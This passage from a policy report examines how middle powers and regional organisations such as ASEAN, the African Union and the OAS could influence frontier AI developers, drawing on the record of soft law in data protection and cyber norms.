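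Restrictions on moving data across borders drew the most complaints in the 260-item mapping, followed by digital services taxes and rules for cloud services. The count is therefore better evidence of how broad the industry's objections are than of opposition to safety tests. CCIA (2025) openly submitted its own list of 516 digital trade barriers in 61 countries, and explained that such filings are a main basis for the US government's annual report on trade barriers.

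That report shows which complaints the government took up. Public Citizen later mapped the 2026 edition and found that it targeted digital policies, including AI rules on transparency and accountability, in 76 countries, up from 65 a year earlier. Public Citizen opposes the industry's campaign and chose the map's categories, but its account of how complaints reach the report agrees with the lobby group's.

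In June 2025, President Trump ended trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada quickly dropped the tax to save the talks, according to a newspaper article carried by Magzter. Canada is richer than nearly every other OAS member, yet it gave up a tax worth billions of dollars to its treasury. A government would probably give up a rule about model testing more readily.

Even a small chance of retaliation can deter a government. Suppose officials see a 5 percent chance that a testing law will provoke a new tariff costing the country's exporters $2 billion a year (both figures are hypothetical). The expected cost is $100 million a year, so the law makes sense only if the government values the developer's compliance at more than that. It might not, because the country's exporters would bear the whole cost of the tariff while most of the safety benefit might go to people in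 other countries.

A wide coalition can help its members resist outside pressure. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that lobby groups exploit differences between national rules and work on one country at a time, and that coordination is the best way to counter them. If all eleven ASEAN members had the same disclosure rule, Washington would find it harder to single one out, although it could still offer a member a lower tariff for leaving the coalition.

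Washington's reaction to a rule also depends on what the rule asks for. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. A foreign request for the results of the same tests would be harder for Washington to call hostile, but it would add less because the tests would already have been run.

### When a government needs the model

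Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows a different kind of dependence. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, so Anthropic withheld it from the public. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that Anthropic instead gave access to the US government, 12 partners (mainly American technology companies and banks) and more than 40 unnamed organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also had access, and Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. Most other governments and central banks had no access.

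Indonesia could block Grok because Indonesians had other chatbots and the harm was obvious. A government that wants a model to find security flaws in its banks' software before criminals do is in a much weaker position. Without access to the model it has nothing to block, and if it does have access, refusing the model would leave its banks exposed. The developer knows that the government would have reason to refuse only if it judged the harm from an insufficiently tested model to be greater than the value of the protection.

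The US government can also interrupt access, as its licensing order to Anthropic showed in June. A ministry in Nairobi that depends on an American model therefore has to stay on good terms with both the company and Washington.

But dependence does not always prevent bargaining. Britain had specialists who could evaluate Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published an assessment in April. The EU had a large market and a regulator. The published account does not establish why Anthropic made each decision, but governments with something to offer did better than the rest. The gap may be short-lived if open-weight models such as Kimi K3 catch up, because no company can withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

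### China as supplier and negotiator

Chinese models give other countries an alternative to American ones, but Beijing is preparing to control that supply too. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a 16 October draft of export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover foreign customers who use a model through a website, app or API, and it exempts technology that is already public.

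China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft, a bank in Jakarta could keep running an open-weight model it had already downloaded, or send questions to a service in China. But Chinese officials could refuse to let it run a restricted model in its own data centre. The draft therefore makes future Chinese models a less dependable substitute, especially for governments that don't want to send sensitive data abroad.

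China has also used trade as punishment. In 2020 it restricted imports of Australian barley, wine and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. That dispute was not about technology rules, so it is only weak evidence of how Beijing would react if Vietnam demanded tests from Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The United States and China may settle some questions without other countries. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to reopen government talks on AI safety, which had stopped in 2024. In *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, Phar and Li (2026) warn that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would manage crises between the superpowers but leave Southeast Asia exposed to the side effects of their technology.

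### Certifying and mediating between rivals

Rivalry between the United States and China could also give middle powers a role in verifying claims about AI. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) notes that nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how an advanced model reaches its answers, and that companies and governments have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and required disclosures, which gives authority to whoever runs checks that others trust. The United States and China cannot readily verify each other's claims, so a capable country with ties to both could do it for them.

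Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither side's models should help anyone make a biological weapon. Neither would let the other inspect its laboratories, but both might accept a Singaporean team that tested the models and reported only whether they passed. Developers in both countries would then have to build models that could pass, so Singapore, a country of six million people, would influence how they trained their models without threatening to close its market.

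Tran gives three examples. South Korea makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips and sent over half its chip exports to China in 2024, but it relies on the United States for defence. It delayed choosing a side and obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying US equipment to their Chinese factories. Singapore hosts undersea cables and large data centres, and industry groups have used its AI governance framework as a template. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to move AI discussions towards development and inclusion, and later negotiations kept some of India's language.

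These are examples of influence, but none shows a frontier developer training or testing a model differently. Korea's gains have also proved fragile. Washington announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the factory waivers. Tran also cites Korea's place in the top tier of an American chip export framework, but the Trump administration rescinded that framework before its main rules took effect. In November 2025 Korea promised Washington that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies, which might make Beijing doubt Korea's neutrality.

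Tran describes the study as an initial exploration of three cases and does not claim that a central position leads directly to leverage. The argument also depends on demand, because Singapore can build an excellent testing service but will certify nothing for the United States and China until both want certification. The talks that reopened this year could create that demand.

A single country can, and probably should, offer certification without its neighbours' approval. A testing body that needed the approval of eleven governments would be slow to update its methods and easier for the United States or China to pressure through a friendly member. ASEAN could later recommend that its members recognise the certificates, so that one set of tests would give a developer access to eleven markets.

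### Coordination after a shock

A crisis can make governments and companies accept arrangements they would otherwise resist. Chatham House cites a 2017 worm, a self-spreading program that disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computers worldwide before a researcher found a way to stop it. A more damaging attack followed within weeks. Such crises have led to new institutions, faster warnings between companies and governments, and better responses across borders.

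Chatham House thinks the alarm over Mythos created a similar opportunity. It recommends that middle powers share information about threats, prepare joint response teams, and create groups in which companies and governments exchange warnings. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels for emergencies. Countries that negotiate as a bloc could also appeal to two interests they share with the developers, which want to earn customers' trust and avoid a breakdown of the systems they depend on.

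Most of this is resilience, which Leicht also favours. It would affect development only if the group used its position to ask for things such as early warning of a dangerous ability or access for testers before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both widened access to their cyber models after the first announcements, so decisions about release can change under public and official pressure. But those changes gave more defenders access and did not make the models safer.

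*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a longer Chatham House study, has similarly modest aims. It recommends that middle powers specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using models from several suppliers. These strategies are meant mainly to give them control over deployment.

Emergency response works best in a small group that has practised together, because an attack can spread before eleven ministries agree on a statement. Warnings need to reach every member, because an attack may spread through a member that was left out to its neighbours. A regional organisation could agree on membership and contact points in advance and let a few technical teams act without another vote.

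### Leverage from chip supply chains

Some middle powers control things that developers cannot quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture many of those chips. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) argues that countries with different strengths can gain bargaining power by combining them. Liu's example is the supply of light-based components for AI chips, in which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each provide a different part.

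This leverage applies wherever a developer's customers live, because a developer that cannot get chips cannot train its next model. A condition on supply would therefore avoid the problem of divisibility.

Carrying out the threat would seriously harm the countries making it. Leicht accepts that chip-producing countries have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". ASML and the Asian chipmakers would lose their best customers, and the United States could retaliate through trade or defence, or by withholding the American parts used in ASML's machines. A cut-off would also work slowly, because the developers already own enough chips to keep training for some time, and it would encourage the target to find another source. Liu notes that South Korea built up its own suppliers after Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to it in 2019.

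Liu therefore recommends mutual dependence, in which each country contributes something the others need, and does not propose threatening developers. A milder condition might be more believable than an embargo. For example, governments that subsidise a chip factory could ask its largest customers to join a shared testing programme.

Leicht discusses a far more drastic plan from Conjecture and ControlAI, two organisations concerned about advanced AI, for middle powers to threaten critical digital infrastructure to stop dangerous development. Leicht objects that any member could gain a great deal by defecting. Milder supply coalitions have the same problem, and it grows with each added member.

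Regional consensus would therefore be a handicap. Only the few governments with something to withhold matter, and most of them are outside the three organisations. Southeast Asia's strength is in assembling, packaging and testing chips. According to Liu, Vietnam wants to raise its share of that work worldwide from 1 to 8 percent in ten years. It is unlikely to welcome a dispute with its future customers. Malaysia also has a large packaging industry, but its trade agreement, if ratified, would require it to follow American export controls.

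### Testing models together

Governments can also learn what a model does without making threats. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including countries that belong to ASEAN (Singapore), the African Union (Kenya) and the OAS (Canada and the United States). In December 2025 the network took a new name that refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

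Its early joint exercises were small and technical. American, British and Singaporean specialists first tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that minor differences in method could change the results. In 2025 Singapore led a test of two other models in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili, and the test found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes did not need the developers' permission for these tests because all three models had published weights, but they would need it to test an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

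Individual institutes with such permission have helped improve a developer's security and safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that American testers had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent and that it had fixed them within one business day. The British institute sent more than a dozen reports of ways around the company's safeguards, and some led to engineering changes that protect users everywhere. Britain is a middle power by the definition used here. No law compelled OpenAI to listen to its testers, who relied on their expertise and the company's cooperation.

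Voluntary testing avoids the two main objections to the indirect route, because it gives Washington little reason to retaliate and does not require a government to give up a model it needs. But a developer can end its cooperation, or agree to tests only when it expects to do well. The network also depends on political support from its members. Chatham House describes the United States as a member "on paper" and points out that the network was not designed for political action.

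Two or three competent laboratories can run a joint test, and a larger group mainly adds languages, local knowledge and readers for the results. Singapore and Kenya took part in joint testing without asking ASEAN or the African Union to approve the questions. ASEAN's AI Safety Network could supply prompts in Thai, Khmer or Tagalog and send the findings to every member's regulators, who could use them without first agreeing with one another.

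## The record of regional soft law in data protection

Governments began testing AI models jointly only in 2024, so data protection offers a much longer record to judge. The OECD issued privacy guidelines in 1980, and APEC (a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States and China), ASEAN, the OAS and the African Union later wrote texts of their own. Data protection is also the closest precedent for AI guidance, because privacy rules have to reach foreign companies that hold data about a country's residents.

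The table shows whether, as of December 2026, each text had led states to pass privacy laws and whether it had changed how companies handled personal data. The first outcome corresponds to the first premise of the indirect route.

| Text | Legal form | Take-up | Change in company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD guidelines, 1980 | Soft law | Australian and New Zealand laws cite them | Many endorsements, little evidence of new practices |
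| APEC framework, 2004; certificates, 2011 | Soft law | A few dozen certified companies after a decade | Outside review of the companies that joined |
| ASEAN framework, 2016; model clauses, 2021 | Soft law | Several members legislated later; no public count of companies using the clauses | Contractual duties for companies that sign |
| OAS principles, 2021 | Soft law | Approved by the General Assembly; no company scheme | None visible |
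| Ibero-American standards, 2017 | Soft law | Eleven countries with laws since the network began in 2003 | No known result from its action on ChatGPT |
| Malabo Convention, 2014 | Binding on states that ratify | 16 ratifications by July 2024, reportedly 20 in 2026 | None visible beyond the effects of national laws |

### The OECD guidelines

In the 1970s several European countries passed privacy laws that restricted sending personal data abroad, and the OECD wanted to keep such laws from interrupting trade. OECD members agreed on eight principles after negotiations that Communications of the ACM describes as difficult. An organisation should limit the data it collects, keep the data accurate, state its purpose, use the data only for that purpose, and keep it secure. It should also be open about its practices, let people see and correct their records, and be accountable for following the principles.

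Legislators could turn these principles into statutes fairly easily, and some said they had. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 cites the guidelines in its preamble, and New Zealand's 1993 act states in its full title that it protects privacy in general accordance with them. None of the bills described earlier cites a regional AI guide in this way. The OECD guidelines also influenced other soft law. An APEC review quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2015) calls them the foundation and starting point for APEC's framework.

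The evidence on companies is weaker. In the early 1980s, well over a hundred American companies and trade associations endorsed the guidelines at the urging of the US Commerce Department. Endorsers did not have to accept an audit or publish a report, so an endorsement is poor evidence of how a company treated its customers' data. Congress also wasn't close to passing a general privacy law for business, so companies had little need to head one off by complying.

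Even the successful part, the spread of national laws, took decades. *162 national data privacy laws and 20 Bills* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2023) reports that the first chart in a specialist newsletter, in February 1987, showed ten national laws. The Australian legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 172 countries with such laws by March 2025 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). An average of 3.3 countries a year have joined the list since Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and the average since 2020 has been 5.4.

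Other researchers count fewer. *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, by Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, includes only comprehensive laws, which probably explains much of the difference. Any count of statutes also overstates their effect. Seychelles, for example, passed a data protection act in 2002, never put it into operation, and replaced it in 2023.

### Which model the laws follow

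Privacy laws share so many principles that a law's resemblance to the OECD's 1980 guidelines is weak evidence that it drew on them. In a 2012 article whose abstract barnoldlaw (2012) reproduces, Greenleaf therefore looked for features that the European texts contain and the OECD and APEC texts lack. One is an independent data protection authority. If a law in Africa or Asia creates such an authority and limits data transfers to countries with weak protection, its drafters probably drew on a European source, directly or through another country's law.

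By this measure Europe is well ahead. Greenleaf (2021) found in *Global data privacy laws 2021* that at least 13 countries updated or replaced their laws in 2019 and 2020, almost always under the GDPR's influence. Twelve more countries passed their first laws the following year, and Greenleaf (2022) judged in *Now 157 Countries* that the GDPR had substantially influenced most of them.

The method can't show that the OECD was the source of anything the two traditions share. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, drafted a binding privacy convention at about the same time as the OECD guidelines, and the two drafting groups were in contact. A defender of soft law can fairly say that the OECD helped settle what a privacy law should contain, and that European law later gave governments a stronger reason to pass one.

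### How adequacy works

That reason is the EU's adequacy procedure. The 1995 Data Protection Directive allowed Europeans' data to flow to other countries only if those countries guaranteed an "adequate level of protection", as the article *The European General Data Protection Regulation* explains, though it had exceptions. The GDPR kept this system. The European Commission examines a country's law and how officials apply it, and if it judges the protection essentially equivalent to Europe's, companies can send data there without further safeguards.

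A company in Paris may want a firm in Mauritius to run its payroll. Without an EU adequacy decision for Mauritius, the two usually have to sign a contract containing the European Commission's standard clauses and check whether local law could defeat them. A competitor in a country with a decision can skip this work. Mauritius wanted the business, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Africa's Data Protection Reforms* recounts that it amended its 2004 law twice to improve its chances of approval, then replaced the law in 2017. An EU decision is still among its aims, so the prospect of one can evidently influence a legislature for two decades.

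Schwartz (2019) found that the EU negotiated with each country, accepted different ways of meeting the requirement and applied it flexibly. Japan obtained an adequacy decision in 2019 after setting up an independent privacy commission and writing extra rules for data transferred from Europe. Those rules did not cover data collected in Japan, so a state can confine a European standard to European data, as a company can.

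Adequacy is only one explanation for the spread of European-style laws. CEPA thinks governments copied them partly to keep data flowing and partly because they shared Europe's concerns. At the end of 2025, many ASEAN and African Union members had European-style laws, but none had an adequacy decision. Some may have hoped for one, and others may have wanted a law that had already been tested.

### Certificates with and without a reward

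APEC offered a lighter alternative, a privacy framework that its ministers endorsed in November 2004. A later version, APEC (2015), promotes "a flexible approach" that avoids unnecessary barriers to information flows. The framework soon drew criticism. Greenleaf (2009) titled a chapter *APEC's privacy framework sets a new low standard for the Asia-Pacific*. Google's chief privacy lawyer endorsed the framework in September 2007. A month later, Pounder (2007) argued in *Why the APEC Privacy Framework is unlikely to protect privacy* that it lacked detail and would lead to national rules far weaker than Europe's. Google's support for an undemanding standard is not evidence that the framework changed anything, though Google may have sincerely wanted a single world standard.

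Governments in the region kept writing data protection laws. Galexia's *Asia-Pacific Region at the Privacy Crossroads* (2008) concluded that the APEC approach had found "little traction", and reported that Peru, China, Thailand and the Philippines were well advanced with legislation. All four eventually passed laws, and the Philippine law drew on APEC's framework as well as European rules.

In 2011 APEC added a certification scheme, the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR). A company describes its privacy practices in a questionnaire, and a private body that its government has approved checks them against the scheme's requirements. The company must correct any shortcomings before it can advertise the certificate. Joining is voluntary, but the US Federal Trade Commission has used its ordinary powers against deception to bring cases against companies that falsely claimed to be certified.

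A decade later only a few dozen companies, mostly American, held the certificate. Over roughly the same period, more than 5,000 American companies joined Privacy Shield, another voluntary scheme in which companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles. The EU recognised Privacy Shield as a basis for receiving Europeans' data until its highest court struck the arrangement down in 2020. Transatlantic trade is very large, and companies could certify themselves without outside review, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that companies join when a certificate gets them something they would otherwise struggle to obtain.

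A few governments have since made the CBPR certificate more useful. Singapore accepts it as a legal basis for sending data abroad, and the 2023 law in Seychelles recognises participation in the scheme. A separate body, the Global CBPR Forum, now runs a worldwide version, which opened on 2 June 2025 (*The Global CBPR and Global PRP System are now live*, 2025). OCBC, a Singaporean bank that already held the APEC certificate, expected to be among the first in Singapore to obtain the new one. In its launch announcement, the Forum also promised additional requirements on sensitive data (Global CBPR Forum, 2025). Government representatives from eighteen jurisdictions attended its March 2026 workshop, hosted by Peru and the United States (*Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) Forum Spring Workshop 2026*, 2026). Governments are therefore interested, but their attendance doesn't show how many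 companies will pay for a certificate.

### ASEAN's framework and its model contract

ASEAN's ministers adopted an explicitly non-binding data protection framework in November 2016. Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines already had data protection laws. Thailand passed one in 2019 and Indonesia in 2022, both closely resembling the GDPR. Vietnam issued a decree in 2023 and passed a law in 2025. The timing is consistent with ASEAN influence, but Thailand had been drafting its law since before 2008, and the heavier duties in these newer laws don't come from the framework.

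ASEAN's digital ministers approved model contract clauses for cross-border data transfers in January 2021. When a company in Singapore sends customer records to a contractor in Vietnam, the two can copy the clauses into their contract. The contractor then owes the sender duties such as keeping the data secure and reporting breaches. ASEAN can't enforce these duties, but a court can enforce the contract, and Singapore's regulator accepts the clauses as a way to comply with the country's data protection law. Companies sign these contracts privately, so outsiders don't know how many have used the clauses or whether they would have signed similar contracts anyway.

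BSA, the software industry's lobby, welcomes this kind of work. Wong and Gudziunaite (2026), writing for BSA, think Southeast Asia is well placed if it keeps aligning its regional frameworks with international standards. Such alignment reduces paperwork for companies that already follow those standards and requires them to add few new protections.

### Latin America and the action on ChatGPT

The OAS General Assembly approved an updated set of thirteen privacy principles in 2021, when Brazil and most of its larger neighbours already had data protection laws. The principles are addressed chiefly to member states, and companies cannot sign up to them. A treaty would go further. *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana* (Remolina Angarita, 2026) reproduces a 2024 proposal for an inter-American convention, which remains a proposal.

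The Ibero-American Data Protection Network has a better claim to influence. Spain's data protection agency and delegations from 14 countries founded it in Guatemala in 2003. Muñoz del Arco's *Red Iberoamericana de Protección de Datos* lists eleven Latin American countries that have since passed data protection laws, together protecting more than 350 million people. The network connects officials who write and enforce these laws, and in 2017 it published common standards. However, the Spanish agency brought European law to the network, and the EU offered a separate incentive through adequacy decisions, which Argentina and Uruguay obtained, followed by Brazil in January 2026, according to Recording Law's *World Data Privacy Laws*. Remolina Angarita's report also proposes updating the 2017 standards to cover AI.

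On 8 May 2023 the network announced a joint action on ChatGPT, the most direct attempt by any of these bodies to influence a frontier developer. DataGuidance's *International* (2023) lists the network's concerns, including OpenAI's legal basis for using personal data, transfers to third parties, weak age controls and security. The network said it would monitor the service and coordinate its members' work, and it advised users to read the privacy policy.

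Italy's regulator had raised some of the same concerns five weeks earlier, with very different results. It could order OpenAI to stop processing data, but the network has no such power and depends on its members' national authorities. Colombia's regulator opened an investigation under its own law (OlarteMoure, *ChatGPT under inspection*, 2023). Spain's agency had already asked the EU's privacy watchdog in April to evaluate privacy concerns about ChatGPT (Tech Newsday, *Spain requests EU to evaluate privacy concerns on ChatGPT*, 2023).

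Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Ibero-American Network coordinated action in investigation into ChatGPT data processing practices* records the joint action as "under deliberation" and lists no later steps. There is no public sign that OpenAI changed its training or its product in response. The company had introduced its worldwide setting for keeping conversations out of training 13 days before the announcement, so that change can't be attributed to the network.

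Brazil's national data protection law has had more effect. In 2024 the country's data protection authority used the 2018 law, which closely follows the GDPR, to stop Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. The indirect route worked from beginning to end here, at least for one company's data, but it started with the GDPR, a European text.

### A treaty that most large states did not join

The African Union chose binding law, and its assembly adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, on 27 June 2014. The treaty needed 15 ratifications, and Mauritania provided the fifteenth on 9 May 2023 (Data Protection Africa, 2023). It entered into force that June, almost nine years after its adoption. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* notes that none of the continent's most powerful states had ratified it, naming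 Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia.

The African Union's status list (2024) showed that 16 of its 55 members had ratified the Malabo Convention by that July. The number was still 16 in October 2025, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025), which attributes the low number to the treaty's design. The treaty covers electronic transactions, personal data and cyber security together, while African governments have generally legislated on data protection and cyber security separately. *The Malabo Convention* (2026), from the campaign group Youth Democracy Cohort, gives a figure of 20 for 2026 and reports criticism that the treaty has no mechanism for monitoring whether states implement it.

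National laws spread much faster. Cottier and Greenleaf (2022), in *Data Protection*, compared the 35 African data protection laws then in force. These laws are only loosely connected to the treaty. According to the African Union's list, 14 of the 35 countries had ratified the treaty by July 2024, six had only signed it, and 15 had done neither. Mozambique and Namibia had ratified it but were not among the 35. The best cases for the treaty's influence are Rwanda and Zambia, which both passed laws in 2021, within two years of ratifying.

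Cottier and Greenleaf checked the African texts for 38 standard features of data protection law, sorted by the generation of European rules in which they appeared. They found a strong European influence on both the national laws and the regional instruments, and found nothing distinctively African in the regional instruments. They trace one line of influence from France's 1978 law and the EU's 1995 directive to Senegal's 2008 law, then to a binding West African act and finally to the Malabo Convention. The convention therefore partly repeated what Senegal had already enacted. Their comparison covers only the wording of these texts, not how regulators apply them.

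Drafters also copied from each other. A Senegalese clause on linking databases reappears in the laws of seven other countries, most of them French-speaking. Foreign experts helped too. A UN telecoms agency, with European support, prepared model laws for southern and central Africa. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the influence of Africa's regional economic communities on national laws "historically minimal". Even in West Africa, where the regional act binds its members, four of the 15 still had no data protection law by 2022.

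National laws have affected companies more than the treaty has. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million, partly for its handling of Nigerians' data. Nigeria had signed the Malabo Convention six months earlier but had not ratified it, and the regulator relied on Nigerian law.

### What carries over to AI

The main cause of convergence in privacy law has no counterpart in AI. A country that copies the EU's AI Act does not gain easier access to European customers, models or computing power, so its government lacks the incentive that Mauritius had. The three regional organisations could create a small incentive themselves if their members recognised the same safety certificates. Privacy Shield's membership suggests that developers would take such certificates seriously if having one saved them enough trouble.

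Privacy laws also had an easier task than frontier AI rules would. Many organisations collect and store personal data every day in the country whose law applies, so a Kenyan regulator can inspect a hospital in Nairobi and order it to improve. A frontier AI developer trains its model abroad, usually before any Kenyan has used it. The 172 national privacy laws have achieved much of their effect by changing how domestic organisations behave, which is little evidence of whether the same countries could change how a laboratory in California tests its models.

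Training data is a partial exception, because models learn from personal information gathered in many countries. Angola's draft revision of its data protection law would criminalise unauthorised scraping, the automated copying of data from websites. But a developer with no staff or assets in Angola could ignore the ban, and it is difficult to remove data from a model already trained on it. Some African legislators are trying to solve the enforcement problem. A Nigerian bill would make social media companies open local offices, and a Kenyan parliamentary report recommended that foreign companies register locally before handling personal data. A similar rule for frontier developers would give a regulator someone to hold responsible, though it could also lead a company to stay out of the country.

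The slow pace of legislation is another reason for caution. Even at the faster rate since 2020, it would take about nine years for 50 more countries to pass privacy laws, while frontier developers replace their models within months. Copied rules can also stay in force after the original has been replaced. Some African countries still have laws based on the 1995 directive, which the GDPR replaced in 2018, and the European Commission has now proposed significant changes to the GDPR (IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory*). An AI law with a fixed computing threshold could become outdated much sooner, so a government that copies one needs a way to change the threshold without passing a new statute.

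The spread of privacy clauses is more encouraging for regional organisations. Legislators copied short, finished provisions from neighbours that shared their language and legal tradition, often without waiting for a treaty. A model clause on AI disclosure could spread the same way if the African Union offered it in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic to parliaments that already have an AI bill. Keeping the clause separate from cyber security and electronic commerce would avoid the combination of subjects that slowed the Malabo Convention.

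## The record of regional soft law in cyber security and military AI

A few powerful states have most of the capability for cyber attacks and autonomous weapons, and most of the governments asking for restraint have little of it. Frontier AI guidance faces the same imbalance, but privacy law does not. In both cyber security and military AI, regional groups have endorsed or written soft law that asks those states to hold back. This work has trained officials and influenced what the United Nations (UN) adopts, but there is little sign that it has restrained anyone.

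### Two of the UN's eleven cyber norms

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The United States, Russia and China took part, as did Malaysia, Kenya and Brazil. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) recounts that the General Assembly welcomed the group's report without a vote and called on all states to be guided by it.

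Under one norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Shutting down a neighbour's power grid in peacetime would almost certainly violate this norm, but breaking into the grid operator's network and hiding there to prepare for a future war might not, because the intruder would not yet have damaged anything. The norm also covers only operations that breach a state's obligations under international law, and governments disagree about what those obligations are.

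Under another norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. If attackers use servers in Malaysia to disrupt hospitals in Chile, Malaysia has not violated the norm just because the servers are there. But once Chile notifies it, Malaysia should acknowledge the message and make a reasonable effort to help establish what happened. Acknowledging the message does not require Malaysia to accept Chile's account.

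### What the regional organisations built

ASEAN became the first regional organisation to endorse the norms in 2018, when its ministers responsible for cyber security subscribed to them "in-principle" and agreed to focus on helping members implement them. In 2024 ASEAN produced a checklist that turns each norm into tasks for particular officials. Malaysia and Singapore championed the checklist, according to The Strategist's *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement*.

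The ASEAN (2025) checklist is much more specific than ASEAN's AI guides. For the norm on misuse of territory, it suggests that a state appoint a national emergency response team, write playbooks for handling attacks, train police and follow the notification procedure in the example above. A ministry can easily tell whether it has taken these steps, though the checklist does not require states to take them all.

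APLN's *After the Checklist* calls the checklist an achievement but notes that it only helps governments identify what they lack. Officials in national cyber agencies may know the norms well while those in defence ministries and telecoms regulators do not, and abilities still vary widely among the eleven members. RSIS's *Southeast Asia’s Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) also reports considerable progress and lists putting the checklist into practice among the remaining priorities.

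The Organization of American States (OAS) chose confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as sharing policies and contact details, that make governments less likely to misread each other's actions. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes eleven of them. By 2025 the OAS directory had 84 contacts for cyber policy, including 22 in foreign ministries, and the secretariat regularly sent test messages to see whether the contacts replied. About 70 percent of members were sharing their national policies. The OAS had trained more than 850 officials since 2017.

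Governments used the contact network in 2022, when the Conti ransomware gang attacked Costa Rica's government. The network was useful, although Conti was a criminal group and the network was meant to help governments respond.

On 29 January 2024, the African Union's Peace and Security Council unanimously adopted a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace*, written for EJIL: Talk! by the special rapporteur who drafted the position, describes the process. Many governments had too few specialists to form a view, so more than 200 diplomats, lawyers and other experts first attended training sessions funded by Canada. Germany and Britain helped pay for a later meeting at which members negotiated the draft.

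Despite foreign funding, the African Union's common position does not seem to simply suit its funders. As reproduced in CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, it says that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful, however small the harm. Britain rejects the idea that sovereignty creates a separate rule of this kind in cyberspace.

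### Which regional ideas reached the UN

Regional bodies have influenced the UN most clearly through their contact directories. In 2022, UN members agreed to set up a worldwide directory and explicitly described it as building on regional experience. It opened on 9 May 2024, when 92 states had named contacts (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). The UN sent its first test message weeks later and ran its first simulated incident in March 2025. The OAS had run a simulated crisis for its own network in 2019.

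UN expert groups mentioned national contacts in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, so the idea did not originate with the regional organisations. The OAS adopted its first measure on contacts in 2018. But states that had used regional contact networks could explain which officials to name and how to test whether they answered. Dominioni found that proposals for exercises won little support at first, but gained more once governments presented them as ways to make the directory work.

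ASEAN's influence on the UN checklist is harder to establish. In 2022, Singapore was telling other delegations about ASEAN's work. A year later, UN members asked their chair, a Singaporean diplomat, to draft a checklist for all member states. But the UN draft appeared in 2024, before ASEAN published its final version, and ASEAN's footnotes cite the UN text for several steps, including the notification procedure. The two groups of drafters evidently borrowed from each other. Kastelic notes that the UN's final report in 2025 only "took note" of the UN checklist, which is weaker than adopting it.

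The African Union submitted its position to the same UN talks (Digital Watch, *African Union submits position on international law to OEWG*). *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes a lasting split in those talks between states that think existing law is enough and states that want a new treaty. The African Union took a middle course by asking for a UN declaration. The final report contains neither a declaration nor the view that even harmless intrusions are unlawful.

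A common position can still affect international law more slowly, by helping to form customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Custom arises when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it. The African Union's statement on behalf of 55 governments is evidence of that belief. The EU published its own common understanding ten months later, and the two texts together express the legal views of 82 states. But the texts disagree on some points, and custom also requires states to follow the rule in practice.

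### Whether attacking states held back

Kastelic, Dominioni and Pleil examine what governments said and set up. None of them measures whether a norm, or a regional organisation's endorsement of one, led the states behind cyber attacks to hold back. Pleil adds that even research on how governments carry out confidence-building measures is limited.

Restraint is difficult to measure because outsiders see only the attacks that somebody detects. An attacker that seems to have stopped may have chosen other targets or become better at hiding. The security company FireEye tried to measure it in 2016, after China and the United States agreed not to steal commercial secrets from each other's companies. It found that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but that the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Even if the decline had followed the agreement,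 it would be weak evidence for regional soft law, because the agreement was between two governments, one of which had threatened sanctions.

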